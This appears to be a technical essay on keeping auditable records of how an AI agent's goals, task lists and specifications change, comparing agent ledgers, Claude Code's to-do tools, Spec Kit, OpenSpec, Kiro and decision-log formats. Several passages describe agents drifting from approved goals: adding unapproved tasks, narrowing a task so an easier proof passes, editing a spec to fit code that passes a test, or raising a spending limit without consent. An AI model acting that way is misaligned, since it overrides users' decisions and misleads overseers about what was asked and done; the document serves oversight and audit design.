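The software rewrites the ledger file on every update. It also keeps separate files for steps, facts and notes, which it only adds to. If a fact changes from "cheapest room €380" to "cheapest room €410", the auditor can find both values in the facts file and look up the steps that produced them.

Mostafa and Saha claim that these files are enough to reconstruct an entire run. That seems right for the agent's actions but less so for its intentions, because none of the add-only files records the plan. When the planner replaces one subgoal with another, the old one disappears from the ledger file. An auditor might infer it from the steps or find it in a note. The planner produces some reasoning along with its next steps, but the paper doesn't list that reasoning among the ledger's contents. A fourth add-only file containing each version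 of the plan and the planner's reasoning would supply most of the missing information.

To handle long conversations, SuperBrowser also strips out old screenshots, failed attempts and reasoning before every call to the model, then inserts an up-to-date view of the ledger. Unlike Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw, the goal doesn't depend on a summary.

However, the roles see different parts of the ledger. The orchestrator sees all of it, while the worker sees the active subgoal, the three latest steps, the five most recently used facts and any dead ends at the current web address. Mostafa and Saha don't list the goal in the worker's view. If the goal includes "under €400 in total" and the active subgoal is only "book a room near the river", the worker may not see the limit unless it is among those five facts. An unchanged goal in the ledger therefore doesn't show an auditor that the worker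 could see that goal when it acted.

Fixing the goal also leaves no obvious place to record a legitimate change. If the user writes "make it four nights", the software could store the message as a constraint among the facts, but the goal would still read "three nights". The software would then need a rule for which entry takes priority. An entry's step number could show an auditor when the new constraint appeared, but not which person or web page it came from.

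It is also unclear who writes the plan. According to the text, the planner sets it, but according to a diagram caption, the planner can only read the ledger, and the worker changes it through the memory software. Perhaps the software saves the plan for the planner. An auditor would need to know, because if one writer records several roles' decisions, the auditor can't tell from an entry which role made the decision.

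### MechMath's restricted ledger

Cao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *MechMath Agent Team*, were concerned about agents claiming progress they hadn't made. Their system works on open problems in mathematics, where one task can occupy many agents for a long time. Each item in its task ledger has an identifier, a task description, an owner and a status.

Software outside the model maintains the ledger, allows a status to change only according to fixed rules, and checks that every pending item has an owner. Only the orchestrator may request a change, and the agents that do the mathematics can't write to the ledger. For example, a rule could require a proof checker to accept a file for a lemma before the lemma moves to "done". An agent that only announced a proof would not change the status.

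This is a firmer protection than asking a model not to edit a file, as Anthropic does with its feature list, but it covers only part of what an auditor needs. The owner field identifies the agent responsible for the work, which may have had no part in deciding to create the task. None of the four fields records who requested a task or why it changed.

Rules about when a task's status can change don't necessarily prevent changes to its description. Suppose agents repeatedly fail to prove that a statement holds for all whole numbers. MechMath's orchestrator can respond to a deadlock by opening a new line of work "under alternative constraints", which might mean trying the statement for prime numbers only. That is a sensible way to explore the problem. But if the orchestrator then narrowed the original task's description to match, the agents could prove the easier statement, the proof checker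 could correctly accept it, and the status could move to "done" without breaking a rule. An auditor would need the original description to see that the agents had solved a different problem.

Giving only the orchestrator write access doesn't help when the orchestrator makes the mistake. In Abdo and Brom's project, the orchestrator added four unapproved tasks after misreading a reply about a book's figures.

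MechMath keeps better records of its results than of its task list. Each agent works in its own folder and can't alter files earlier agents produced. Cao and colleagues say every version of a file can be traced to the agent that wrote it. If MechMath also saved a copy of the ledger after each change, an auditor could compare versions of the task descriptions as well as the proofs.

### Claude Code's to-do list

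Claude Code can keep a simpler record, a list of items that Claude marks as pending, in progress or completed. Claude Code has stored changes to this list in different ways over time.

Claude Code first used a tool called TodoWrite. According to Anthropic, each call replaced the whole list, but from version 2.1.142 sessions instead used a set of task tools, with one call to create an item and another to update it.

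TodoWrite and the task tools both leave a history in the session's message stream, but the auditor has to read them differently. Each TodoWrite call contains the complete list, so the auditor can see what changed by comparing neighbouring calls. An item that Claude drops is missing from the next list, which is easy to overlook. With the task tools, Claude removes an item by setting its status to "deleted", and the deletion has its own entry. However, the auditor has to replay every call up to a given moment to see the whole list at that point.

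This can go wrong in two ways. The call that creates an item doesn't include its identifier, which appears only in the tool's result, so a log that keeps the calls but not the results might show that Claude deleted item 3 without showing what item 3 was. Claude also sometimes gives a field a slightly wrong name, such as `id` for `taskId`. Claude Code corrects this before running the call, but the message stream still has the wrong name, and a script that looks only for the correct one will miss the update.

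Since version 2.1.268, Claude Code has turned on its to-do list tools by default only for Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and older models, so a run with a newer model may have no list. Anthropic says this is because newer models keep track of multi-step work without a written list.

This may well be true of the work, but turning the tools off also removes a record. A team that moves to a newer model could lose its to-do history without noticing, and an audit script that finds no changes to the list could wrongly report that the plan never changed. The team can turn the tools back on by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TODO_TOOLS=1` or by naming one of them in the list of tools the session may use without asking. Anthropic advises doing this only when an application reads the calls, which includes keeping a log for an audit. It also helps to check at the start of each session that the tools are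 present.

Even with the tools on, the list is a limited record of the goal. Its items are usually Claude's breakdown of the request, and the documentation describes no field for the original request, who asked for an item, or why Claude deleted one. If a user asks for five things and Claude deletes the fifth, the auditor can see when it happened but not whether the user agreed. Claude also decides when an item is complete, and may skip the list for short requests.

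The calls last only as long as the messages around them. Claude Code deletes its saved transcripts after about 30 days, as Manji noted, so a team that wants to audit older runs has to copy the calls and their results elsewhere.

### How the designs compare

None of these designs has a dedicated field for recording who asked for a change to the goal. The table covers what their developers describe, and a team could record more by saving extra logs.

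| Design | Is the original goal kept? | Are old versions kept? | Is a reason recorded? | Is a source recorded? | Who can write? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | Not listed as a separate part of the ledger | Only in logs | Only in logs | No field described | The orchestrator |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | In the message that starts the run | Yes, if the application saves the planning events | With plan review on, the stall flag or the person's feedback | With plan review on, the person's reply shows a requested revision | The manager; a person can request revisions |
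| SuperBrowser | Yes, in a part that can't change | Yes for steps, facts and notes; no separate history for the plan | For dead ends, but not for changes of plan | A step number for each fact | The worker, through the memory software |
| MechMath | Only as task descriptions | Yes for agents' output files; not described for the ledger | No field | No field; the owner is whoever does the work | The orchestrator, under fixed rules |
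| Claude Code's to-do list | No | Yes, as calls in the message stream | No field described | No field described | Claude |

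## Specification files and the history they keep

A task ledger or to-do list usually serves one run. A specification file stays in the project after the run ends, so an auditor may still find it a month later, along with some record of how it changed.

In spec-driven development, people and agents write down what the software must do before an agent writes the code. Microsoft's *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes the specification as a shared source of truth for people and AI. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) adds that teammates and later agents can read a specification, unlike a goal that a developer states only in a chat.

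Teams usually keep specifications as text files in the same Git repository as the code. Git is a version-control system that stores a project's history as commits, each a saved set of changes with an author, a date and a message. An auditor can recover any earlier version of a specification that was committed, even when the file now contains only the latest text.

### From specification to task list

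Most tools divide the work among three files, and the agent uses each one to write the next. OpenSpec's *Concepts*, the documentation for one such tool, has an example in which developers shorten a website's limit on idle sessions from 30 minutes to 15. For the original limit, the files might look like this:

| File | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | What the software must do and how to tell that it does | "Sessions expire after 30 minutes of inactivity" |
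| Plan or design | How to build it | Store the time of each user's last action and check it on every request |
| Task list | Steps that the agent ticks off | "Add the idle check to `session.py`" |

An auditor can trace a changed file back to a task, and the task back to a requirement, but can go no further unless the requirement identifies the person or message it came from. A requirement the agent invented can lead to just as tidy a plan and task list as one the user asked for.

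Real specifications often mix the first two kinds of content. Agarwal and colleagues had a language model judge a sample of 1,000 specs and estimated that 77.6% contained implementation detail, although OpenSpec and GitHub's Spec Kit both tell users to leave it out. Many edits to a specification therefore have nothing to do with the goal. For example, renaming a function may change the spec but not the intended behaviour.

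### A changed requirement in Spec Kit

GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) introduced Spec Kit, an open-source toolkit that works with coding agents such as GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. The user types a command for each stage, and the agent carries it out.

| Command | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| `constitution` | Records standing rules for the project, such as keeping a public interface compatible |
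| `specify` | Writes the specification, `spec.md` |
| `clarify` | Settles unclear requirements with the user |
| `checklist` | Checks the quality of the requirements |
| `plan` | Writes the technical plan, `plan.md` |
| `tasks` | Writes the task list, `tasks.md` |
| `analyze` | Compares the specification, plan and task list |
| `implement` | Writes the code |
| `converge` | Looks for remaining gaps and may add tasks |

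For smaller features, GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* describes a shorter path that skips `constitution`, `clarify`, `checklist` and `analyze`, so an auditor can't assume that every feature went through `analyze`.

During that analysis, the agent looks for contradictions, duplicates, gaps and requirements that have no task. *speckit-analyze*, a published copy of the command's instructions, forbids the agent to modify any files and requires the user's approval before follow-up edits. The model may not follow these instructions, but an auditor can check whether any files changed by comparing them before and after the analysis. The agent delivers its findings as a report, which a team would need to save to use as evidence.

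The analysis can catch a change that the agent made in only one place, such as when `spec.md` has a 15-minute limit and a task has a conflicting 20-minute limit. But if the user asked for 15 minutes and the agent wrote 20 in all three files, the files match, so someone still has to compare `spec.md` with the user's request to find the error.

The `converge` stage can also add tasks after the agent has started building. GitHub's *Adopting Spec Kit in an Existing Project* advises users to repeat implementation and convergence until the feature is complete. Each added task is a revision by the agent, much like the four tasks that Abdo and Brom's orchestrator added to an approved file. The task format partly helps an auditor trace tasks to requirements. In the examples in Context7's *spec kit*, each task has a number, and some have a label such as `[US1]` that links the task to a user story in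 the specification. Setup tasks have no such label, so an auditor has to read them to work out which requirement they serve.

Suppose the session limit changes from 30 minutes to 15 after the feature is finished. Spec Kit had no documented advice on maintaining old specifications until June 2026, according to Agarwal and colleagues. GitHub's guidance now gives teams three choices, and *spec driven development*, a guide from the software vendor Verdent, names each one and lists its risks.

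| Approach | Rule | After the change | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-forward | Leave finished feature folders alone and create a new one for new requirements | The old folder has 30 minutes and the new one has 15 | Duplicate information in several folders |
| Living spec | Edit `spec.md`, then regenerate the plan and tasks | `spec.md` has 15 minutes; 30 survives only in Git | Losing the reasons given in the old plan |
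| Flow-back | Edit any file first, then bring the others into line | All files have 15 minutes; 30 survives only in Git | Files that disagree without anyone noticing |

Flow-back makes it hardest to tell who changed the goal. An agent might set the limit to 20 minutes in the code to make a test pass, then update the specification to match. If the user had asked for 20 minutes, the finished files would look the same. A team can make the two cases easier to tell apart by committing a changed requirement, with a pointer to the request, before the agent changes any code.

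Spec Kit doesn't enforce any of these approaches. WOLIKIMCHENG (2026), the contributor who proposed the guide, explicitly excluded changes to the tool's commands and templates. Verdent warns that if a team doesn't choose one, half of its members may edit tasks directly while the other half treat the specification as authoritative.

Git is optional in Spec Kit. A team that edits `spec.md` without Git or another way of saving versions has only the latest text. Even with Git, the commands use a state file to identify the user's current feature, and switching branches does not change that file. A developer could switch branches, ask for the 15-minute limit and have the agent revise the wrong feature's specification.

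### The same change in OpenSpec

OpenSpec keeps the main specs, which describe how the system behaves now, in one folder and proposed changes in another. OpenSpec's *Core Concepts at a Glance* recommends giving each change its own folder with a proposal (the reason and scope), a design, a task list and a delta spec, which lists only the requirements that will change.

In the documentation's example, the shorter session limit is part of a change called `add-2fa`, which adds two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity when a user logs in). Its delta spec has three entries:

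| Heading | Requirement | What archiving does to the main spec |
|---|---|---|
| Added | Two-factor authentication | Adds the requirement |
| Modified | Sessions expire after 15 minutes, "(Previously: 30 minutes)" | Replaces the old requirement |
| Removed | "Remember Me", no longer needed with two-factor authentication | Deletes the requirement |

When the work is done, the user archives the change. This merges the delta into the main spec and moves the whole change folder to an archive, with the date at the start of the folder's name, such as `2025-01-24-add-2fa`. The date shows when the change was archived, which may be well after someone asked for it.

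This format makes it easy to spot when an agent expands a task without being asked. A user who requested only two-factor authentication can see from the delta that the agent also plans to shorten sessions and remove "Remember Me". The delta includes a reason for the removal but not for the shorter sessions, and neither entry records who wanted the change.

In the example's original requirement, users must log in again after a session expires. The modified version leaves out that line, and the note about the previous version records only the 30 minutes. The line was probably omitted just to shorten the documentation's example. In a real project, though, archiving would remove it from the main spec, and an auditor who relied on the note would miss the change. Comparing the full old and new texts is safer.

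When a requirement is removed, the delta in the example gives its name and the reason but not its wording. An auditor would have to find the old wording in Git or in the archived change that first added the requirement.

Tessl's *openspec sync specs*, a copy of one set of OpenSpec instructions, has an agent merge the delta into the main specs. The agent could make a mistake or alter something else while editing, so the auditor should also confirm that the main specs changed only as the delta described.

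A bigger weakness is that the archived proposal may not be the one the user approved. OpenSpec encourages people to revise any document as they learn, including the scope of the change, and promises that "Nothing locks." Agarwal and colleagues list no required approval for OpenSpec in their comparison of tools. As with any editable task statement, an agent could therefore drop a requirement it can't meet, and the archived files would still match each other. To keep a baseline, the team can commit the change folder when the user approves it and record the commit's identifier.

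### The same change in Kiro

Amazon's Kiro creates three files for each feature: `requirements.md`, `design.md` and `tasks.md`. For a bug, `bugfix.md` replaces the requirements file. Requirements follow a fixed pattern, so the session limit might read "WHEN a session has been inactive for 30 minutes THE SYSTEM SHALL end it". Böckeler's *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (2025), which compares three tools, reports that Kiro's tasks refer to the numbers of the requirements they serve.

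To change the limit, the user edits `requirements.md` or asks Kiro to do it. Kiro's *Best practices* explains that the user then selects "Refine" in the design file, which updates the design and the task list. Verdent's *kiro spec driven development* adds a last step, "Sync Files", on the task list.

A month later, `requirements.md` gives the limit as 15 minutes. The auditor can find the task that cites this requirement but has to look in Git for the old limit. The citation also doesn't show which version of the requirement the agent worked from, so a completed task that cites requirement 2.1 could date from when the limit was still 30 minutes. If someone has since inserted a requirement and renumbered the list, older references to 2.1 may point to a different requirement.

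Kiro also lets users start with the design. According to Verdent, they update the design first and then ask Kiro to regenerate the requirements so that they remain feasible. This is sensible when a technical constraint limits the options, but it means a requirement can change because of the design and not because the user wanted something different. An auditor who sees a new limit in `requirements.md` should check whether the design changed first.

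Kiro can provide evidence of approval. Its standard workflow asks for approval between phases, and the user can open a review window to comment on exact passages. A comment such as "make this 15 minutes" would be strong evidence of who asked for the change, so it is worth saving with the specification. The Quick Spec option creates all three files in one pass without approval gates, so their existence doesn't prove that a user approved each one.

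### What an auditor could recover a month later

The table assumes that the team committed the files before and after the change. It shows Spec Kit used with a new folder for each change, because its living-spec option leaves much the same evidence as Kiro does.

| Question | Spec Kit, new folder per change | OpenSpec | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the limit now? | In the latest folder that covers it | In the main spec | In `requirements.md` |
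| What was it before? | In an older folder | In the delta if the agent noted it, otherwise in Git | In Git |
| When did it change? | In Git | In Git, with the archive date as a rough guide | In Git |
| What work did it lead to? | In the new folder's task list | In the archived task list | In tasks that cite the requirement |
| Why did it change? | In the new specification, if someone explained it | In the proposal, if someone explained it | In the design or a commit message, if someone explained it |
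| Who asked for it? | Only if someone saved or cited the request | Only if someone saved or cited the request | Only if someone saved or cited the request |

A reader can't reliably answer the last question from the commit's author field. Git records the account that made the commit, and an agent may be using a person's account, as Manji found with approvals on GitHub.

### Living specs and accumulated change records

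Kiro's files are a living spec, which the team edits in place to describe what it currently intends. Spec Kit's flow-forward option produces a change record, in which each change has its own file and earlier files remain. OpenSpec keeps both a living spec and a change record.

A living spec is easier for an agent to use. An agent that needs the session limit can read one file and see that it is 15 minutes, without reading about the earlier limit of 30 or features the team has since removed. An auditor who opens the same file can see the team's current requirements but not how the team arrived at them.

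An accumulated record preserves the sequence of changes and, if people wrote them down, the reasons for them. It takes longer to read, and longer still with every change. In the repositories that Agarwal and colleagues examined, the median archived OpenSpec change had 292 words in its spec file, while the median main spec had 527. Fifty archived spec files of 292 words each would total 14,600 words, not counting their proposals, designs and task lists.

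With a purely accumulated record, an agent also has to find every relevant change and work out which came last. If it searches the project for "session expires", it may find the 30-minute limit in an old folder and follow it. Agarwal and colleagues warn that agents may take outdated intentions from an archive in the current project folder, because agents usually see the files there.

Moving the history from the folder to Git avoids that risk, but people then have to look for it, and Agarwal and colleagues note that developers don't commonly review old commits. As with the task statement, it is usually worth keeping both the living spec and the archive. The agent can work from the living spec and be told to open the archive only for questions about history.

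A few practitioners in the study threw specifications away once the work was done. An auditor could still recover them from Git if they had been committed first. Otherwise, the only remaining evidence might be in tests, an issue tracker or the memories of the people involved.

### What public repositories contain

Agarwal and colleagues work at Carnegie Mellon University and Google, and their study is the broadest look so far at how people use these files. It draws on three sources:

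- They analysed 154 Reddit posts and comments, of which 99 were relevant to the practice.
- They interviewed 21 practitioners, including eight who had built and released a tool of their own.
- They examined 266 active and popular code repositories.

The repositories come from SpecMine, a corpus the researchers built by searching GitHub for files named `spec.md` or `specs.md`. It contains 470,795 such files from 73,030 public repositories. Kiro uses different file names, so its files came from a separate search. The practice is very new, and 92% of the files in SpecMine first appeared in 2026.

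Many public repositories are homework, copied templates or brief experiments. To filter these out, the researchers kept only repositories that used an identifiable tool, had at least ten stars (a rough sign of popularity) and a recognised open-source licence, and had at least ten commits that changed specifications. They also excluded archived repositories and copies of other projects. The remaining 266 repositories held 36,890 specs, 78.4% of them from OpenSpec. The overall figures therefore reflect OpenSpec much more than Kiro, which supplied only 13 of the repositories.

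These results matter most for an audit:

| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Spec files with a single recorded commit | 81.5% |
| Spec files with a single recorded author | 98.3% |
| Archived OpenSpec changes | 19,067 |
| OpenSpec capability specs, its main specs for each part of a system | 6,644 |

There are about three archived changes for every capability spec. OpenSpec adds a new file for each change, while the team keeps revising the same capability spec, so the ratio doesn't show that developers prefer accumulated records.

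The number of commits also varies greatly with the kind of file. Of the archived changes, 95.4% had a single recorded commit, compared with 47.4% of capability specs, and 30.2% of capability specs had three or more. An auditor who wants to see how one requirement evolved is therefore more likely to find out from the history of a capability spec than from that of a single archived file.

The authorship figure gives limited information about who wrote the specs. Nearly all the people interviewed had agents draft their specs, while they supplied the intention and reviewed the result, so one recorded author could be a person, an agent or both working together.

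Evidence of review is also scarce. The researchers found 1,731 comments on specific lines of a specification, and bots wrote 68.5% of them. People started only 112 comment threads across 31 repositories. Teams may have discussed their specifications in meetings or chats, but an auditor with only the repository would usually find no sign that a second person had approved a requirement.

Specifications and code also tend to change together. In a wider set of 5,979 pull requests (proposals to merge changes) that touched a specification, 81.2% also changed code. This makes it easier to find the code for a requirement. But if both changes are in the same commit, the auditor can't tell whether the agent followed a revised specification or revised the specification to fit its code.

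### Why the number of commits understates revision

Agarwal and colleagues counted commits at each file's current location and missed any made before the file was moved, so the 81.5% figure does not show that four out of five specifications never changed. OpenSpec moves every completed change to its archive, so a delta spec with five commits in the folder for open changes might appear to have only one after the move. This probably explains part of the 95.4% figure for archived changes.

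The earlier commits still exist, and an auditor can often find them. `git log --follow` can trace a file through renames and moves, but it may fail if someone heavily edited the file while moving it. The auditor can then search the history of the old location directly.

Developers often squash several commits into one before merging, to keep the project's history short, but this loses more information. Suppose the user changes the limit from 30 minutes to 15 on Monday, the agent raises it to 20 without approval on Tuesday, and the user changes it back to 15 on Wednesday. After a squash, the history shows one change, from 30 to 15, and omits the agent's revision and the user's correction. The original commits may survive in the pull request or on someone's computer, but an auditor can't count on that.

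Other revisions never reach Git. People in the study refined their specifications over several rounds with an agent, and anything they changed before the first commit would not appear in the repository's history. Counting commits can also overstate how much a specification changed, since a second commit may only correct a typo. Reading the differences between versions is more reliable than counting the versions.

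### What changed, but not why

Even a complete series of versions may leave out the reason for a change. Agarwal and colleagues found that most archived change records are agent-drafted descriptions of what changed, not explanations of why. According to OpenSpec's documentation, however, the archive preserves both what changed and why.

The two accounts may be compatible. OpenSpec puts the reason in the proposal, but in their content analysis the researchers judged each specification file without checking neighbouring files. They don't report how many records lack a reason. The archives could therefore contain more explanations than the study suggests.

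A stated reason still doesn't prove that anyone made a request. OpenSpec's sample proposal for a dark colour scheme begins, "Users have requested a dark mode option to reduce eye strain". It doesn't identify any of those users or link to anything they wrote. In a real project, the agent might have summarised 40 support messages or made up a plausible motive, and an auditor reading the archive would see the same sentence either way.

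## Recording each revision and where it came from

An auditor could have checked the claim if the proposal for a dark colour scheme had linked to the support messages behind it. A revision entry is a short form that records the details of one change and links to its source. A person or a program adds an entry each time the goal changes.

### What an entry contains

Suppose the user in the Lisbon example extends the stay to four nights, and the agent then can't find a room for under €400. It proposes a limit of €450, which the user refuses, and then one of €430, which the user accepts. The entry for the last change might look like this:

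| Field | Filled-in entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | Later entries have no clear way to refer to this one |
| Clause changed | Price limit | An auditor can't pull out every change to one requirement |
| Old text | "Under €400 in total" | Nobody can undo the change, or notice that the clause had already changed without an entry |
| New text | "Under €430 in total" | "Raised the limit" leaves the auditor guessing how far |
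| Time | Proposed Tuesday 10:20, approved 10:26 | An auditor can't tell whether the agent booked before it had permission |
| Proposer | Orchestrator | The agent's idea may look like the user's |
| Source | Search results saved at step 41; cheapest room €424 | Nobody can check the evidence for the change |
| Reason | Four nights cost more than €400 on all three sites | A later agent may undo the change, or keep it when it no longer makes sense |
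| Approver | User, message of Tuesday 10:26: "OK, up to 430" | An auditor can't tell an agreed change from goal drift |
| Replaces | Price limit in entry 0, the baseline | Two limits seem to apply at once |

The record of each revision should include the whole old clause and the whole new one, because a short note about the difference can leave something out, as the note in OpenSpec's sample change file does.

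The time of approval matters because people sometimes approve a change after the agent has made it. In the week before Manji's company began enforcing its approval rule without exceptions, 18 of 59 merges lacked a valid approval or a passing check beforehand. Fourteen of them received an approval after the merge, and four never did. If those records had held only an approver's name, the 14 late approvals would have looked as if they had been given before the merge.

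The source field should point to something that will still exist when the auditor looks for it. Web pages change and transcripts expire, so it is safer to save a copy of the search result or message with the entry.

Small edits don't need all ten fields. Correcting a typo or switching to another booking site doesn't change the goal, so a saved copy of the old version and a one-line reason are probably enough. The full entry is for changes to what the user asked for, the limits of the work, or the test for when it is done.

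### Rebuilding the goal from its revisions

With a full set of entries, the current goal is the baseline with all approved revisions applied in order. If G₀ is the baseline, rₖ is entry number k, and Gₖ is the goal after that entry, then:

Gₖ = apply(Gₖ₋₁, rₖ)

If no one with authority approved the entry, "apply" leaves the goal as it was. The hotel record would then produce these versions:

| Entry | Change | Outcome | Goal afterwards |
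|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | User approved | Four-hundred-euro limit, three nights |
| 1 | Three nights become four | User asked for it | Four-hundred-euro limit, four nights |
| 2 | Limit rises to €450 | User refused | Four-hundred-euro limit, four nights |
| 3 | Limit rises to €430 | User approved | €430 limit, four nights |

To find out what the agent should have been doing at 10:00 on Tuesday, an auditor applies only the revisions approved by then. If the user later goes back to the €400 limit, someone should add entry 4 and leave entry 3 in place. Without entry 3, a room the agent booked for €424 while the higher limit applied would look like a breach.

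The old text is a check on this calculation. If an entry gives the old limit as €420 but the rebuilt goal has €400, an entry is missing, someone edited the goal without recording it, or the agent was working from the wrong version.

Rebuilding a goal from its recorded revisions only works if applying a revision always gives the same result. Agentic Redux, the agent design in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, meets this condition by using a fixed function to compute each new state from the old state, the action and the time. A goal record can meet it by storing the exact new wording. If an entry contained only "relax the price limit a little", a language model might turn it into €420 on one attempt and €450 on the next.

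A weakness of the model is that it can combine revisions the user never considered together. Suppose the user accepts €430 for four nights and then cuts the stay to three. Applying both revisions gives three nights for up to €430, although the user agreed to the extra money only because of the fourth night. Agentic Redux was built for a related problem, in which one agent may spend $45,000 and another $60,000 from a shared budget of $100,000. Each purchase alone is within budget, but an agent that sees only its own part of the system can't tell that together they exceed it.

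One remedy is to tie each approval to the version the person saw and ask again if that version changes. GitHub can do this for code. At Manji's company, it cancelled 106 approvals on 84 of 332 proposed changes in under three weeks because someone had altered the code after the approval. In 29 of those cases, however, the alteration only brought the proposal up to date with the main code. One of the company's engineers told Manji that approving an unchanged proposal again took "close to zero effort" and added little. For a task statement, it may be better to ask again only when a related clause changes. A change in the number of nights should prompt a new approval of the price, but a request for a quiet room probably needn't.

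### Which sources can authorise a change

The source of a revision affects what the agent may do with it:

| Kind of source | Example | Can it authorise the change? |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | "Make it four nights" | Yes, for what the user asked |
| User's approval of an agent's proposal | "OK, up to 430" | Yes, for the version the user saw |
| Discovered fact | The cheapest room costs €424 | No |
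| Another agent's suggestion | The browsing agent recommends a fifth night because it is half price | No, unless the user gave that agent the decision |
| Agent's own inference | The user lands at 22:00, so an airport hotel would be better | No |

When the user requests a revision, they are both proposer and approver, so one message can be evidence for both fields. When the user approves an agent's proposal, the evidence needs to include both the proposal as the user saw it and the reply. Keeping the reply word for word lets an auditor judge how clear it was. Abdo and Brom's orchestrator took an ambiguous reply as consent, and an entry that said only "authors approved" would have hidden the ambiguity.

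People most easily mistake a discovered fact for permission, because it can make a change look unavoidable. The €424 price means the user can't have four nights for under €400 at any hotel the agent found. But the user could pay more, stay three nights, move the dates or sleep on a friend's sofa, and the choice depends on what they care about. The price can therefore justify a proposal to raise the limit, but the user still has to accept it.

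A worked example by Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, takes apart a similar leap. They start from the argument that schools should fund music lessons to raise maths scores because pupils who take lessons score higher. They split it into three claims:

- Pupils who take music lessons score higher. This can stand for now if the data support it.
- Lessons raise scores. Chang and Chang put this on hold, because family income might explain both the lessons and the scores.
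- Schools should therefore fund lessons. They reject this as stated, since it depends on the unproven second claim and ignores alternatives such as maths tutoring.

The agent's case for €430 divides in the same way. An auditor can check the price against the saved search results. The agent also predicts that a higher limit will secure a room, but somebody else may book the room first. Its claim that the user ought to spend the extra money is a judgement about the user's preferences, which search results can't settle.

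An agent that stops to ask about every surprise is not much use to a user who is asleep. The user can give permission in advance by writing, "If nothing is cheaper, go up to €450." The approver field would then point to that message, and the source field to the search results that met the condition. An auditor needs evidence both that the user gave permission and that the condition was met.

### Older records of requirements and decisions

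Engineers wanted to know where requirements came from long before there were AI agents. A 1984 IEEE standard counted a software specification as traceable only if the origin of each requirement was clear. Gotel and Finkelstein (1994), in *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem*, defined traceability as the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement. They divided that life into the part before a requirement enters the specification and the part after, when people turn it into a design and code. They attributed most of the problems blamed on poor traceability to the earlier part.

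Mucha, Kaufmann and Riehle (2024) reviewed 77 articles, published between 1992 and 2022, on linking requirements to origins such as interviews, meeting records and older systems. They found much less research on these links than on links from requirements to code.

Recording where a revision came from should be easier with an agent than in a meeting. A request to an agent usually arrives as a typed message with a sender and a time, so software can save the link between the revision and the message without anyone having to reconstruct a discussion, but it must do so when the revision is made.

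Software teams also have a well-established form for recording decisions. Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011) proposed a numbered text file of a page or two for each important choice about a system's structure. Each file has a title, the context, the decision, its status and its consequences, so that newcomers don't have to accept or change an old decision blindly. If a team reverses a decision, it keeps the old file, marks it as superseded and links it to the replacement. It never reuses a number.

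Practice has since become a little stricter. *Architecture Decision Record* (2026), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, advises teams never to reopen or change a record once they have accepted it, so that the log shows how long each decision governed the work. It also recommends listing the serious alternatives and any change in circumstances that should prompt the team to reconsider. Both would help in a goal record, where an entry for the €430 limit could note that the user also considered three nights, and that the limit should go back to €400 if a cheaper room turns up.

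Decision records are weaker at documenting approval. In Cognitect's format, the "accepted" status means that the project's stakeholders agree, but none of the format's five parts has a place for their names or for evidence that they agreed. An auditor who finds "accepted" in a file that an agent wrote needs those details, though a small team that works together every day may not.

### OpenAI's execution plans

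OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* applies a similar idea to its coding agent, Codex. It gives instructions for writing an execution plan, a file that Codex keeps up to date during a long job. OpenAI reports that a very similar file enabled Codex to work for more than seven hours from one prompt.

Each plan has a decision log, and every decision in it takes this form:

- Decision
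- Rationale
- Date/Author

Whenever Codex revises the plan, it must add a note at the bottom describing the change and the reason for it. If it follows these instructions, an auditor gets a dated list of decisions with reasons, which is more than most of the ledgers and to-do lists above provide.

The format has no field for who approved a decision or which message prompted it. If an entry reads "Decision: end idle sessions after 15 minutes. Rationale: better security. Author: Codex", the user may have asked for 15 minutes or Codex may have chosen it. Codex probably made many of the logged decisions itself, because OpenAI tells it to "resolve ambiguities autonomously" and not to ask the user for next steps. These instructions let it keep working for hours, but the user may not see many of the decisions until after Codex has acted on them.

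The old wording can also disappear, because Codex has to carry each revision through every section of the plan, including the statement of purpose if the revision affects it. At the end, Codex compares the result with the "original purpose", but by then the file may contain a revised one. However, under the guidance, Codex should commit its work often, so an auditor may be able to recover earlier versions from Git. OpenAI invites users to customise the instructions, and they could quickly add "Source" and "Approved by" lines to the log.

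OpenAI also bases a guide to modernising old software on these plans and presents the method as one that architects and risk teams can audit. Both groups could use the log to follow the technical reasoning, but they would need other evidence to find out who agreed to a change in what the software does.

### TRACE and Agentic Redux

In TRACE, the design with the music-lessons example, an agent system must write a record with a verdict before it makes any lasting change, such as saving a memory or approving a plan. Each record is typed, meaning that it has named fields with fixed kinds of content. The fields include the claim, the evidence, what is missing, who or what wrote the record, and where each part came from. If a record breaks the format, the software rejects it and lists the faults. The software never edits a stored record, but saves each correction as a new revision linked to the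 old one.

Chang and Chang illustrate this with a flood rescue. A prediction program reports high confidence that a route will work, but its reliability scores contradict that confidence. The system puts the plan on hold and requests a drone observation, then revises the claim and approves a different route. The original claim stays in the record, so an auditor could see what the system claimed before the observation and what led to the revision.

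Chang and Chang separate evidence from the authority to act. A favourable verdict means the evidence supports a claim, but the system that reads it must still decide under its own rules whether to act, wait or ask a person. None of the main fields they describe records a person's approval, so a team would have to add one. The format check also can't verify whether a field's content is true. TRACE is a proposal, and Chang and Chang have left the experiments for later.

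Agentic Redux has a stricter division of labour. Its agents can only propose changes. A separate decision-maker that can see the whole system checks each proposal against fixed rules. Every decision produces exactly one log entry, whether the decision-maker accepts the proposal, refuses it or passes it to a person. If it refuses, it records which rule the proposal would have broken. A person who steps in may override the rules but must log the decision in the same format.

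Refused proposals are also worth keeping in a goal record. If the agent in the hotel example books a room for €445, entry 2 shows that it had asked for a limit of €450 and been refused. Without that entry, the booking might look like a misunderstanding about tourist tax. A team could also treat repeated requests to loosen the same limit, all refused, as a warning that the agent is likely to overstep it.

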